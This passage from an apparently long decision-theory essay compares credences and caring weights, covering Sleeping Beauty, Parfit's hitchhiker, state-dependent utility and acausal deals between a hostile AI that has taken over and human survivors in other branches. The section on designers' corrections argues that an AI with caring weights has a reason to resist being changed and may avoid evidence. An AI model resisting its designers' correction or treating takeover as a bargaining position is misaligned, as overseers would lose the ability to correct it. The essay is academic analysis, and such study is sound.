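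DiGiovanni replies that Beauty would avoid the loss if she could commit on Sunday, because she can see then that the two bets together lose money. If she couldn't commit, then on waking she thinks tails more likely, and the first bet is already in the past. He also objects to choosing beliefs by how well they work with a decision theory. The loss depends on Beauty following EDT and caring about what her other awakening wins. If that were a reason to reject SIA, how likely she thinks tails is would have to depend on her ethics.

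He argues that agents who refuse to update can fail the same test, so declining to update doesn't guarantee good policies. Suppose a coin toss decides how many of ten people get red jackets: one chosen at random on heads, all ten on tails. Anyone in a red jacket may accept a bet that pays $4 on heads and costs $1 on tails. Someone who sees her red jacket, keeps her credence in heads at one half, and considers only her own money values the bet at $1.50. But before the jackets were handed out, a policy of accepting had an expected value to her of 0.5 × 0.1 × $4 − 0.5 × $1, a loss of 30 cents. If she updates using either SIA or SSA, her credence in heads falls to one in eleven, and she refuses the bet.

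Schwarz, in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, gives a reason to think that earlier selves do have some authority. He considers agents whose evidence about their position in the world gets worse over time, and argues that they should keep the beliefs their better evidence supported. Otherwise their beliefs foreseeably become less accurate, and they are open to simple Dutch books. If he is right, rational belief on Monday can depend on what one knew on Sunday, which is hard to explain on DiGiovanni's picture of separate decision-makers. But this doesn't show that an agent should keep giving weight to worlds it has ruled out, because in that case its later evidence is the better evidence.

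### Parfit's hitchhiker

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a traveller stranded in the desert. A driver who is very good at reading people will take her to town only if he predicts that she will pay him when they arrive. While she is stranded, she wants to be someone who would pay. Once she reaches town, she already has the ride and the world in which he left her behind isn't real, so paying would only cost her money. If the driver can tell that she would reason this way, he leaves her in the desert.

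This story came up under Matolcsi's post because the survivors' position is similar. While he was still afraid of hostile AI, Matolcsi wanted to promise that he would spend resources on rescuing other worlds if his own turned out safe. He worried that a million years later he would no longer see the point, and described the promise as his present self yelling at his future self. Dai asked why the future self would listen. A child might vow to spend all his money on comic books if he ever got rich, but the adult would ignore the vow. DiGiovanni agreed, and asked how Dai could then endorse UDT, which can require a later self to do things that are no longer in its interest. Dai answered that he no longer fully endorsed UDT. If his future self followed it, it would be because that self thought it was right, not because of an old commitment.

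In a comment collected in *All of Wei Dai's Comments + Replies*, Dai then considers someone who cares only about the real world and is sure there is only one. Her later self knows more about which world that is. If her decision theory still makes her want to bind that later self, Dai thinks something must be wrong with the theory. Wanting to bind her later self would make more sense if her values kept changing, so that she cared only about whichever worlds she was in at the time. But he finds that kind of altruism counterintuitive.

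DiGiovanni replied that the two selves have different incentives. At the cash machine, the traveller is better off keeping her money, while in the desert she is better off if the driver predicts that she will pay. He saw nothing puzzling in this and doubted that it should be called a difference in values.

I think DiGiovanni's reply answers the part of Dai's objection about information. The traveller knew in the desert exactly what she would see if she reached town, so her later self has learned nothing that her earlier self overlooked. She wants to bind herself because the driver responds to a prediction of what she will do, and her later self's knowledge makes that prediction worse for her. The two selves still disagree about one payment, even though they want the same things for the same person. Dai sees this disagreement as a fault in the theory, while DiGiovanni sees it as a result of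 decision-makers having different evidence. DiGiovanni suspected that people just have different intuitions about this.

Joe Carlsmith, another philosopher, presses the point differently. In the desert, the traveller would gladly rig a bomb to blow off her arm in town if she didn't pay, so he asks why she shouldn't skip the bomb and just pay. DiGiovanni replies with a case in which the traveller's mother, who values her daughter's survival as much as the traveller does, meets them in town, and the harmless driver demands that the mother burn $5. The daughter is already safe, so the mother has no reason to burn the money. He thinks the traveller in town is in the same position.

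The bomb does make a difference, because it changes the later self's options. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes full binding as turning one's future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without making a decision. He considers it uncontroversial that anyone who can do this before a prediction is made should do so. Merely intending to pay is a much weaker commitment. DiGiovanni worries that people overestimate what their intentions can achieve in acausal deals, since they could still change their minds.

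Another way to make the traveller pay is to give her a reason that still holds in town. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* proposes treating such payments as cooperation with one's past self, a consideration separate from decision theory. This could work even for someone who cares only about the real world, as long as she cares about cooperating with her past self there. DiGiovanni similarly notes that someone who has promised a friend to keep a secret may not want to tell it, even if she could get away with it, because of her conscience.

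An AI may be able to bind itself far more thoroughly than a person can by rewriting its own code. In the discussion under *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, Dai argued that most agents in the universe will probably descend from agents that did this, and so will have stopped updating in this way. It seemed odd to him that almost nobody would update if updating is correct. DiGiovanni replied that those agents' predecessors will have bound them, whereas no predecessor bound him. He accepts that an agent should bind itself when it expects to benefit, judged by its credences at that moment. An AI that followed his advice might therefore honour a deal with a world that it ruled out after binding itself, but it would refuse the same deal if it had ruled that world out before.

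## Second treatment of the weights: how much the agent cares about each world

An agent that has not bound itself can still have a reason to honour a deal with a world it has ruled out, if its weight on that world measures how much it cares about that world rather than how likely it thinks that world is. Wei Dai proposed this idea in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), which lists four things the weights might be.

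| Which worlds are real | What a weight measures | Dai's complaint |
|---|---|---|
| One | Belief about which world is real | Which world gets to be real seems arbitrary, and most possible worlds are lifeless, so we would have been very lucky |
| All | Belief about which world one is in | Before any observation, no world seems likelier than another, but the weights can't all be equal |
| All, to different degrees | How real the world is | Which worlds are more real seems arbitrary |
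| All | How much one cares about the world | Which worlds one cares about seems arbitrary, but perhaps values are allowed to be |

DiGiovanni holds the first view. The problem with the second is that equal weights on the infinitely many possible worlds would add up to either zero or infinity, rather than one.

Dai's general objection is that starting weights should express total ignorance, and no set of weights does. Someone who adopts the universal prior has to pick a programming language, and anyone who looked at the resulting weights could work out which one. Dai asks where that information came from if the agent has not yet observed anything. He considers the answer that evolution put it in our genes, but the same question then arises about the weights evolution started from, because evolution would have learned roughly as an updating agent does.

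Dai leans towards the fourth view because it accommodates arbitrariness best. A parent, for example, doesn't need evidence to justify caring more about her own children than about a stranger's. The drawback he sees is that how to weight worlds becomes another hard question about values, and it may never have an answer.

An agent's choices may not reveal which view it holds until evidence arrives. The expected-value sum multiplies each world's weight by the utility of the outcome there, so a weight of 0.2 and a utility of 10 contribute as much as a weight of 0.4 and a utility of 5.

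### Counterfactual mugging with caring weights

In counterfactual mugging, the agent gets $10,000 on heads only if it would pay $100 on tails. Suppose the coin has landed tails. If the weights are credences, they are now 0 for heads and 1 for tails, so paying is worth 0 × $10,000 − 1 × $100 = −$100. If they are caring weights of 0.5 each, the agent has learned which world it is in but has no reason to care less about the other one, so paying is still worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. The agent therefore prefers to pay even if it never promised to.

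Such an agent usually makes the same choices as an agent with credences. Suppose it has caring weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on worlds A, B and C, and sees something that rules out A. Usually nothing it can do affects A, so A adds the same amount to the value of every option and drops out of the comparison, leaving B and C weighted 3 to 2. An agent with credences would rescale them to 0.6 and 0.4, the same ratio, so it would make the same choice. This is why Dai regards updating as an approximation to UDT that works in most situations. The approximation fails in counterfactual mugging because what happens on heads depends on what the agent would do on tails.

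An agent might also update partly. With a prize of $10,000, it should pay as long as it cares about the heads world more than 1% as much as it cares about the tails world. In a version Dai has considered, where the prize is $101, an agent that kept equal weights would still pay, for an expected gain of 50 cents, but one that cared 2% less about the heads world after seeing tails would refuse.

He takes partial updating seriously because of selfish values. Someone who wants money for herself and has just seen tails may not care about a version of her who saw heads. In the discussion of *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, Dai was still undecided whether people with such values should freeze them, rewind them, or keep a decision theory that looks irrational. The gardener doesn't have this problem because its goal is for gardens to exist, regardless of who plants them.

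### Whether the other worlds have to exist

*Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* argues that nobody can defend this kind of choice without an unusual claim about reality. Its test case is blackmail by a predictor who doesn't threaten anyone he expects to refuse. Suppose he threatens an AI the moment it is switched on, before it has had time to commit to refusing. The threat has already been made, so if only this world counts, the AI has no apparent reason not to pay.

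The post gives three ways to make sense of refusing. There may be other branches of reality where refusing keeps the AI from being blackmailed. Refusing may also make the present situation impossible, so that something else happened all along. Or the AI may be an abstract computation whose output determines what happens in the physical world. The author is sympathetic to these claims but wants defenders of functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of UDT, to admit they are making them. The author thinks people on LessWrong were more open about this when UDT was the leading theory there.

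In a footnote, the author considers simply caring about other worlds without saying whether they are real, but dismisses this as a formal trick, arguing that nobody cares about things they don't believe in at gut level. Dai's original proposal for UDT, which he quotes in a comment on the post, allowed for this option. In it, he assumed that all mathematical structures might exist physically, or that we might have preferences about them directly, in which case they wouldn't need to exist physically.

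Scott Garrabrant, another decision theorist, has developed a view close to the second option. He thinks there is an infinite multiverse of mathematical structures, and that no part of it exists more or is more likely than any other. In his dialogue "Preferences without Existence", a man hears about creatures that evolved in a computer simulation with very simple rules. One of them has invented a device that would destroy their universe. The man hopes they survive, though he will never find out. He keeps hoping after the programmers cancel the simulation, because his hope was about what those rules lead to, whether or not anyone runs them. When he hears that the rules actually take millions of bits to write down, he still hopes, but much less.

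Because this man cares more about simple worlds, he acts just like someone who thinks simple worlds are more likely. His friend objects that he doesn't really expect to see simple things. The man answers that he prepares for them because his actions matter more to him in the cases where he sees them, and asks how that differs from expecting them.

One commenter doubted that evolution could have produced such preferences, since it adapts organisms to their own environment, not to a mixture of all possible ones. Garrabrant replied that his choices don't affect worlds that don't contain him, so caring about those worlds carries no evolutionary disadvantage. Another commenter complained that it makes little sense to care less about people because their physics is uglier. Dai suggested that one could care about everyone equally by treating each world as the output of a computer fed an endless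 string of random bits. More strings produce a simple world than a complicated one, so there are in effect more copies of the simple world's inhabitants. Garrabrant uses the same reasoning but wouldn't say "more copies", because he thinks the only measure of how many copies there are is the one he assigns.

If Garrabrant is right about his own values, the footnote's claim about what people can care about is too strong. The claim is even less plausible for an AI, whose goals need not be limited to things it believes exist.

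### Caring about quantum branches

Philosophers of physics arrived at caring weights independently. If every outcome of a quantum measurement happens, it is unclear what it means for one of them to have a probability of 70%. Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, answers that the probability measures how much to care about the branch where that outcome happens.

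Suppose Alice is about to measure whether a particle's spin is up or down. Afterwards, one successor of hers will see "up" and another will see "down". The philosopher Simon Saunders had argued that she should feel uncertain which of them she will become. Greaves replies that Alice has nothing to be uncertain about, because she knows she will see "up" and will also see "down", though nobody will see both. Instead, she needs a way to weigh her successors' interests against each other. Greaves follows Derek Parfit in holding that caring about one's future just means caring about later people who are related to one's present self in the right way. Alice will have two such successors, so she should care about both, in proportion to the squared amplitudes of their branches.

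In one of Greaves's examples, the agent can sign a form before the measurement. If she signs, the successor who sees "up" has to eat olives, which she hates, and the one who sees "down" gets chocolate. If she doesn't, neither gets anything. Suppose olives are worth −1, nothing 0 and chocolate 1, and the "down" branch has a weight of 0.7. Signing is then worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4, so she should sign. This calculation has the same form as one about risk, even though she is certain of everything that will happen.

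Greaves rejects the seemingly fairer rule of caring about every branch equally, because there is no definite number of branches. Physics separates them only approximately, and dividing them slightly differently can change their number enormously while leaving their total weight the same. The physicist David Deutsch and the philosopher David Wallace had tried to prove that a rational agent must weight branches by their squared amplitudes. Their proof assumes that the agent doesn't care how a device carries out a given measurement. Greaves points out that an agent who cared about how many successors she had might well care which device was used, since one might produce more branches than another. Greaves therefore accepts the squared-amplitude rule more or less as a basic principle. She thinks this is no worse than accepting that people should look after their own future selves, which is also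 hard to justify to someone who doesn't care about theirs.

Greaves's argument doesn't fully support UDT. It concerns how a person should care about her successors, and after the measurement neither of Alice's successors is a successor of the other, so it gives the one who saw "up" no reason to make sacrifices for the one who saw "down". The same is true of a hostile AI that has already taken over and the AIs in the survivors' branches. It would want planets there only if its goals extended to other branches. Greaves also argues that agents with caring weights should update their confidence in physical theories based on what they observe, because otherwise someone could sell them bets that lose money in every branch.

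Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, prefers caring weights to uncertainty about which successor one will become, but denies that rationality determines what the weights should be. Normally we ignore an unlikely victim because we are confident that he won't exist. If Everett was right, the victim does exist, in a branch with a low weight. Price imagines losing a leg to a shark. Surgeons offer to replace it by copying his whole body and taking a leg from the copy. He is uneasy about leaving a legless twin in another ward, and feels no better on learning that the other ward is in a branch with a very low weight.

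Price also questions whether to add up weighted outcomes at all. A parent could leave $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. Nobody is worse off under the second will, but many people would prefer the first because it is fairer. Greaves suggested that branches are different from heirs because everyone who benefits is oneself. Price answers that decision theory has never required people to benefit from the outcomes they prefer, since a dying man can prefer some futures to others without expecting to see any of them.

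Dai could accept most of this, since he already thinks of the weights as values. It is a bigger problem for the acceptance rule, which multiplies outcomes by weights and adds them up. If an AI cared about branches the way Price's parent cares about children, no choice of w_A and w_B would reliably predict its choices. An AI might also refuse to discount a branch for having a small squared amplitude, and then the survivors' offer could be worth accepting even if their share of the branches was 2⁻⁷⁵.

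### Updating as indifference to worlds without oneself

Benja Fallenstein, who has also written about updateless reasoning, turned the comparison around and asked what an updating agent would have to care about if its weights never changed. Let P(w) be the starting weight of world w. Let m(w) be 1 if w contains the agent with its present evidence, and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that is indifferent to worlds without itself chooses the act a that maximises

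Σ P(w) × m(w) × u(w, a),

where u(w, a) is the utility of doing a in w. An updating agent maximises the same sum divided by Σ P(w) × m(w), the total weight of the worlds that fit its evidence. If its choice has no bearing on whether it exists, this divisor is the same for every act, and the two agents always choose alike. In counterfactual mugging, the indifferent agent values paying at −0.5 × $100 = −$50, the updating agent values it at −$100, and both refuse.

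DiGiovanni would say that he ignores such worlds because they aren't real, not because he doesn't care about them. But someone who saw only his choices in cases like these couldn't tell which reason he had.

Fallenstein thinks that both agents go wrong when their choices bear on whether they are in the situation. In a milder version of the example, a predictor wakes you in 2100 and may give you a button that lowers your utility by one unit if you press it. You get the button only if humanity flourished and the predictor expected you to press it, or if humanity died out and the predictor expected you not to. Humanity's fate was decided long ago, so pressing the button would only lower your utility.

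Suppose flourishing is worth 1,000 and extinction 0, the two have equal starting weights, and the predictor is always right. Across all worlds, a policy of pressing is worth 0.5 × 999 = 499.5 and a policy of not pressing is worth 0.5 × 1,000 = 500. The indifferent agent ignores worlds where it has no button. It values pressing at 499.5 and not pressing at 0, because an agent that wouldn't press has the button only in the world where humanity died out. It therefore presses, and so does the updating agent, which reasons that if it presses, humanity must have flourished.

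Indifference is also odd because it gives every world without the agent a utility of zero. Adding the same amount to the utility of all the other worlds can therefore change what the agent does, whereas adding a constant to an ordinary utility function changes nothing. Fallenstein concludes that hardly anyone really has these values, and that it is better to stop updating.

### Sleeping Beauty without a credence in tails

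The previous treatment left the gardener with several rules for updating on its own existence and no agreed way to choose between them. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, tries to do without these rules. He uses only the probabilities an outside observer would assign, the fact that identical copies choose alike, and what the copies want for each other.

His main example is again Sleeping Beauty, who wakes once on heads and twice on tails. Each time she wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. The most she should pay depends on how she combines what her two awakenings gain. For a price of *x* pounds, the expected gain is:

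- if she adds their gains: ½ × 2(1 − *x*) − ½ × *x* = 1 − 3*x*/2, so she should pay up to ⅔
- if she averages their gains: ½ × (1 − *x*) − ½ × *x* = ½ − *x*, so she should pay up to ½

The ½ in these sums is the chance of tails before anyone woke up, so Beauty never has to decide how likely tails is now that she is awake. If she adds, she bets like someone who accepts SIA and gives tails a probability of two thirds, and if she averages, like someone who accepts SSA and gives it one half.

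Selfishness is ambiguous. Suppose the two possible awakenings are separate people, Beauty and Snow White, and on heads only one of them exists, with equal chances. If Beauty cares only about her own body, she loses nothing when only Snow White exists and buys the coupon. Her expected gain is ½(1 − *x*) − ¼*x*, so she should pay up to ⅔. But if on heads she cares about whichever of them exists, because that person is psychologically just like her, she should pay only up to ½.

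A familiar problem with SSA is that its results depend on who counts as an observer. Armstrong also shows that this problem reappears as a question about whom the agent cares about. If Beauty averages over eight other people as well as her own awakenings, the most she should pay rises from 50p to about 64p, and this maximum approaches two thirds of a pound as the number of other people grows.

With this method, Beauty also avoids the earlier pair of bets that together lose her $2. If she adds her gains and uses the original chances, the second bet is worth ½ × $12 − ½ × $19 = −$3.50, so she turns it down.

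Beauty still needs a reason, once awake, to follow a plan that made sense on Sunday. Armstrong assumes that an agent can commit itself to a later decision if its later self will remember the commitment and want the same things. He argues that newly created copies, for whom there was no Sunday, should still choose as if there had been one, because how a situation came about shouldn't matter. DiGiovanni would object to the assumption about commitment, since he doubts that having planned something is enough reason to do it.

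For the gardener, the method replaces a question about belief with one about its goal. In the earlier case, a small world has one gardener and no telescope-maker, and a large world has nine identical gardeners. Suppose that each of the nine has its own telescope-maker, the two worlds have equal starting weights, and each gardener can give up one garden for a possible ten. If the dependence is 0.15, each gardener in the large world expects to get back 1.5 gardens, a net gain of 0.5. If the gardener adds up the results for all the gardeners in each world, trading is worth ½ × 9 × 0.5 − ½ × 1 = 1.75 gardens. If it averages over them instead, trading is worth ½ × 0.5 − ½ × 1 = −0.25. The gardener wants as many gardens as possible to exist, so it should add, and therefore trade.

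### Caring only about pleasant worlds

If the weights are values, it is unclear what stops an agent from choosing convenient ones. A commenter on *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* asked why he shouldn't adopt a "wishful thinking" prior, which puts all the weight on worlds where everything turns out as he would like. There are infinitely many such worlds, and there are also worlds where people get what they want by covering themselves in red body paint. He saw no reason to care about the simple worlds that science describes, some of which will kill him, if no fact singles out one world as real.

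Dai replied that the commenter presumably doesn't have those values, because he also cares about worlds where things go badly and wants his decisions to improve them. Dai compared changing one's weights to changing one's utility function so that everything has infinite utility. Nobody does this, although it would make every outcome look wonderful. The agent has to judge the change by its current values, and by those values, neglecting the unpleasant worlds would be a disaster.

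Dai then asked whether you would put all your money into lottery tickets if someone gave you a watertight argument that all possible worlds are real. Suppose a $2 ticket has one chance in 300 million of winning $100 million. Someone who cared only about the worlds where she wins would buy it, while someone who weighted worlds by the usual odds would value it at about 33 cents and wouldn't. Dai suggested that if the argument wouldn't change your behaviour much, you already care more about simple worlds.

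The commenter agreed that this was a good point, but he still wondered what he would experience. When he was younger he had tried wishing for things, and he took his failure as evidence about which kind of world he was in. His answer shows a weakness in the test, which is that refusing the lottery tickets is consistent with either treatment of the weights. A person might refuse because she cares about the worlds where she loses, or because she still believes, despite the argument, that she is going to lose.

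Dai's reply is also about the values people happen to have. It doesn't show that an agent with other values would be making a mistake, and Dai doesn't think it would be. An AI could care only about worlds where AIs like it have taken over. It would then have no reason to spare anyone, however many planets the survivors in other worlds offered it in return.

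## When the choice between the two treatments changes the answer

No single choice between deals can show whether an AI's weights are credences or caring weights.

Suppose an agent gives world w the weight P(w), and gives the outcome of act a in that world the utility U(a, w). It ranks acts by the sum Σ P(w) × U(a, w). Now pick any positive number k(w) for each world, let K be the sum Σ P(w) × k(w), and replace the weights and utilities with

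P′(w) = P(w) × k(w) / K and U′(a, w) = U(a, w) / k(w).

Dividing by K makes the new weights add up to one. In each term of the new sum, the factors of k(w) cancel, so the new total is the old total divided by K. Because K is positive and the same for every act, the ranking of the acts does not change.

In the planet deal, the weights were 0.8 and 0.2 and the AI's payoffs were −1 and 10, for a gain of 1.2. If k is 0.625 in the AI's world and 2.5 in the survivors' world, the weights become 0.5 and 0.5, the payoffs become −1.6 and 4, and the gain is 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 1.6, which is still 1.2. An AI with the original numbers thinks its own world is four times as likely as the survivors' world and values planets equally in both, while an AI with the new numbers thinks the worlds are equally likely but values a planet in the survivors' world a quarter as much as one in its own. Both accept offers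 of more than four planets and refuse offers of fewer.

### State-dependent utility

Economists call this the problem of state-dependent utility, because the same prize might be worth more in one state of the world than in another. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that if a person's preferences among gambles satisfy certain axioms, she chooses as if she were maximising expected utility with exactly one set of probabilities. This seemed to let an observer infer anyone's beliefs from her bets. Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, objects that the probabilities are unique only if a given prize has the same utility in every state. The axioms don't imply this assumption, and no choice could refute it. Without the assumption, infinitely many sets of probabilities fit the same bets.

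Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane illustrated the problem in 1990 with two currencies, an example that Baccelli (2019) retells in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*. Suppose a euro will be worth $1 if the first of two parties wins an election and $2 if the second wins. A woman is indifferent between $100 if the first party wins and $100 if the second wins. If dollars are worth the same to her either way, she thinks the parties are equally likely to win. But she is also indifferent between €200 if the first party wins and €100 if the second wins. If euros are worth the same to her either way, she thinks the second party is twice as likely to win. We can't tell from her bets which currency to use when inferring her probabilities.

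Some ways of caring can be detected from a person's bets. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) discusses a case that the game theorist Robert Aumann put to Savage in a letter. Mr Smith's wife is about to have an operation that will either cure or kill her, and a decision theorist tries to work out from his bets how likely he thinks she is to survive. Suppose he thinks her chances are even, and that *x* dollars are worth *x* to him if she lives but only √*x* if she dies, because he would become more cautious without her. For a prize of $100, he would rather bet on an event that has a 10% chance and can happen only if she lives (0.1 × 100 = 10) than on her death (0.5 × 10 = 5). For a prize of $9, he would rather bet on her death (0.5 × 3 = 1.5) than on the other event (0.1 × 9 = 0.9). No set of probabilities fits both choices, so the decision theorist can tell that something besides belief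 is affecting his bets.

If each dollar were worth half as much to him after her death, his bets would be consistent, and we would infer from them that he gave her a one in three chance of dying. A caring weight works like this second case. It scales everything in a world up or down by the same factor, so we can't detect it from someone's bets.

An observer can learn more if the agent has some control over which state occurs. Suppose an agent will get the same prize in either of two states and can make the second more likely without giving anything up. It has a reason to do so if the prize is worth twice as much to it in that state, but not if it merely thinks that state is twice as likely. The earlier proof no longer applies because K now depends on the act. Baccelli shows that an agent's beliefs can be fully identified if it has enough independent ways of influencing the states and any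 dependence of utility on the state is the same for every act. He considers the problem unsolvable for an agent that maximises expected utility and has no such influence. An AI can't change whether the survivors' world is real, so an evaluator can't use this method on it.

In the earlier paper, Baccelli concludes that a complete solution must use preferences that go beyond actual choices. For example, an evaluator could ask the two AIs what they would accept if both worlds were known to be equally likely. The first would lower its minimum from four planets to one, while the second would still want four. This only works if the AIs answer honestly.

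### The Jeffrey–Bolker rotation

Savage attached probabilities to states of the world and utilities to consequences, while the philosopher Richard Jeffrey attached both to ways the world might be, as *Values and consequences in economics and quantum mechanics* describes. Schwarz explains in *A note on the scaling of desirability* that on Jeffrey's approach, if A and B can't both be true, the value of "A or B" is the average of their values, weighted by their probabilities. Jeffrey's approach gives an observer even more freedom to exchange belief for value.

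Abram Demski, in *Probability is Real, and Value is Complex*, shows this with a diagram, an idea he credits to Scott Garrabrant. Each event has a probability P and a value V, and Q is P × V. Demski draws the event as an arrow that goes P units across and Q units up, so its value is the slope of the arrow. If he turns all the arrows anticlockwise by the same angle θ, their coordinates become

P′ = P cos θ − Q sin θ and Q′ = P sin θ + Q cos θ.

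The arrows keep their order from steepest down to steepest up as long as none of them turns past the vertical, where probabilities would become negative. The new numbers therefore represent the same preferences.

In Demski's example, a traveller chooses between a left path and a right path without knowing which of two equally likely worlds he is in. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city worth 1 and the right path to bandits worth −1. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village worth 0.5 and the left path to a swamp worth −0.5. Suppose he gives each of the four combinations of world and path a probability of a quarter. Going left is then worth 0.25 and going right −0.25. After a turn of 30 degrees, going left is worth about 0.97 and going right about 0.29, so he still goes left. But his path is now evidence about which world he is in. The probability of Left World,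 which was 50% whichever path he took, is now 25% if he goes left and 69% if he goes right.

This matters for acausal trade because an agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) relies on what its own act is evidence for. In this framework, the agent's choices don't fully determine even what it takes its act to be evidence for, so an evaluator can't simply infer from an AI's choices how strongly the AI thinks the distant agent's choice depends on its own.

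A commenter asked how a correlation between a path and a hidden fact could appear just from rotating a picture. Demski agreed that it was weird, but said it followed from the axioms, and that axioms like Savage's avoid it only by "cheating". Another commenter preferred the approach of the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who derived the rules of probability from requirements on consistent belief before introducing values. Someone who takes that approach can accept the algebra and still hold, as DiGiovanni does, that the weights are beliefs. The algebra limits what an observer can learn from an agent's choices, but the agent may still have distinct beliefs and values.

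### After the evidence arrives

Rescaling alone does not change how an agent responds to evidence. Suppose the two AIs in the planet deal see evidence that is four times as likely in the survivors' world as in their own. The first AI's credences move from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.5 and 0.5, so its minimum price falls to one planet. The second AI's credences move from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.2 and 0.8. It still values planets in the survivors' world a quarter as much as planets in its own, so its minimum price also falls to one.

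A third AI thinks both worlds are real and cares about them in the ratio of 0.8 to 0.2. Evidence about which of them is real gives it no reason to change that ratio, so it still asks for four planets. If the evidence rules out the survivors' world, the first two AIs will refuse any offer, while the third will still accept five planets. How an AI responds to the evidence depends on how much of the weight is credence, because evidence changes only that part.

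An outsider who gets this wrong can make bad decisions. Karni cites a result about insurance where the customer can affect the risk, for example by taking care. An insurer may describe the customer's present preferences correctly with the wrong probabilities and utilities, and then mispredict her preferences after new information arrives. It may then offer her a policy that she is happy to buy but that no longer gives her a reason to take the care the insurer expected.

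### Parties with different weights

Suppose the AI gives its own world a weight of 0.8 and the survivors' world 0.2, while the survivors give the AI's world 0.9 and their own 0.1. Both have linear returns, the survivors value the saved planet as much as any other, and dependence is full. If the survivors give six planets in exchange for the saved one, the AI expects to gain 0.2 × 6 − 0.8 = 0.4 planets, and the survivors expect to gain 0.9 − 0.1 × 6 = 0.3.

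If the weights are credences, the deal is a bet, and sharing evidence could end it. Suppose both sides shared their evidence and settled on 0.85 and 0.15. The AI's expected gain would fall to 0.05 and the survivors would expect to lose 0.05, so the surplus came entirely from the disagreement. If the weights are caring weights, neither side is making a mistake, and learning what the other knows wouldn't change its weights. Each side gives up something in a world it cares about less for something in a world it cares about more, so each really gains by its own standards.

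Some disagreements in credence, such as those between AIs that use the universal prior with different programming languages, could remain after both sides share all their evidence. A deal based on such a disagreement would still be a bet, but sharing evidence would not necessarily lead the two sides to call it off.

The same question comes up when several parties design a joint policy. In the discussion of his post, Demski contrasts two results. The economist John Harsanyi showed that parties with identical beliefs can cooperate by maximising a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, showed that if their beliefs differ, the weights have to shift as evidence comes in. Suppose two parties start with equal say, and one thinks a planet is 90% likely to be dry while the other thinks it is 30% likely. If the planet turns out to be dry, the first party's goals count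 three times as much as the second's. Both can agree to this bet beforehand because each expects to gain influence by being right. If 0.9 and 0.3 were caring weights instead of probabilities, the same policy would give each party more say in the worlds it cared about more, without either party having lost a bet.

### What the designers of an AI can correct

Suppose designers think an AI's weight of 0.2 on the survivors' world is too high. If the weight is a credence, they can show the AI their evidence and check how often things it thought 20% likely have happened. If it is a caring weight, no record of predictions counts against it. The AI also has a reason to resist being changed. The planet deal is worth 1.2 planets by its present weights, and a version of the AI with a weight of zero would refuse the deal, so the present AI would count the change as a loss.

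Not every number in such an AI would be a value, though. An AI that cares most about simple worlds might miscalculate how simple a particular world is, and so give it the wrong weight. The AI would want its designers to correct the mistake. Garrabrant compares this kind of weight to an instrumental goal, which an agent has only because it serves another goal.

An AI with credences may have a reason to avoid evidence too. Before it knows which world it is in, it also values the deal at 1.2 planets. But if it is going to find out before it has to do its part, the survivors can predict that it will refuse, and they will give it nothing. So it would rather bind itself to the deal first, or not find out. Once it finds out, it has no objection to its new credences, whereas an AI with caring weights would still object to its new weights after its designers announced them.

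Designers who reward an AI only for its choices may not know which kind they have produced, because both kinds would earn the same rewards unless training includes cases where they choose differently.

### If alignment was either easy or hard

Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. Suppose an AI starts with 50% credence that alignment is easy and 50% credence that it is hard. Humans keep control in 99% of quantum branches if it is easy, and in one branch in a billion if it is hard. The AI then finds that it has taken over. The survivors offer it the deal from *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, but the number of planets in the deal has not yet been decided.

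At full dependence, the AI's break-even exchange rate is the weight on the branches where it wins divided by the weight on the branches where humans win. With the starting weights, the AI wins in 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.505 and humans win in 0.495, so the AI breaks even if it receives about 1.02 planets for each planet it gives up.

If the AI instead updates on having won, its credence that alignment was easy falls to 0.5 × 0.01 / 0.505, or about 1%. If it still values planets in other branches, it multiplies that 1% by the humans' 99% share, and it needs about a hundred times as much in return for what it gives. If it becomes certain that alignment was hard, only one branch in a billion contains anyone who can give it anything.

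| How the AI treats its victory | Weight where it wins | Weight where humans win | Break-even price for one planet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its starting weights | 0.505 | 0.495 | 1.02 planets |
| Updates, but values all branches | 0.990 | 0.0098 | 101 planets |
| Is certain that alignment was hard | almost 1 | 0.000000001 | a billion planets |

The number of planets the AI requires in return depends on how it updates on its own existence. Under SIA it requires 101, because AIs that have won occupy a hundred times as large a share of the branches if alignment was hard as they do if it was easy. It also requires 101 under SSA if the observers are the AIs, with one in each branch. Under minimal SSA, its credence that alignment was hard stays at one half, because some AIs win even if alignment is easy, and it requires only 1.02.

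Between the last two rows, the number of planets the AI would demand is roughly one divided by its remaining credence that alignment was easy. An AI with a credence of one in a million would demand about a million planets. An AI able to take over the world could probably also work out a good deal about why its makers failed, so the number could rise quickly.

If the survivors update on their own success in the same way, they instead become almost certain that alignment was easy and that AIs took over in only 1% of branches. If they value a saved planet as much as any other, they will then give up at most 0.01 / 0.99 of a planet for it, or about a hundredth. An updating AI requires 101 planets in return, so the survivors would have to value the saved planet at about 10,000 ordinary ones to accept. If both sides keep the starting weights, the survivors only need to value it at slightly more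 than one ordinary planet.

### Being updateless about mathematics

The figure of 1.02 planets holds only if the AI keeps giving half its weight to the possibility that alignment was easy, even after it knows that alignment was hard. If the difficulty depended on accidents of history, there is at least a possible world in which alignment was easy. But the difficulty may depend largely on mathematics. What a given learning algorithm does with given data is a matter of calculation, like the result of dividing 507 by 13. If the calculation shows that alignment is hard, then it is hard in every quantum branch and every possible world, so the grateful survivors don't exist even if modal realism is true.

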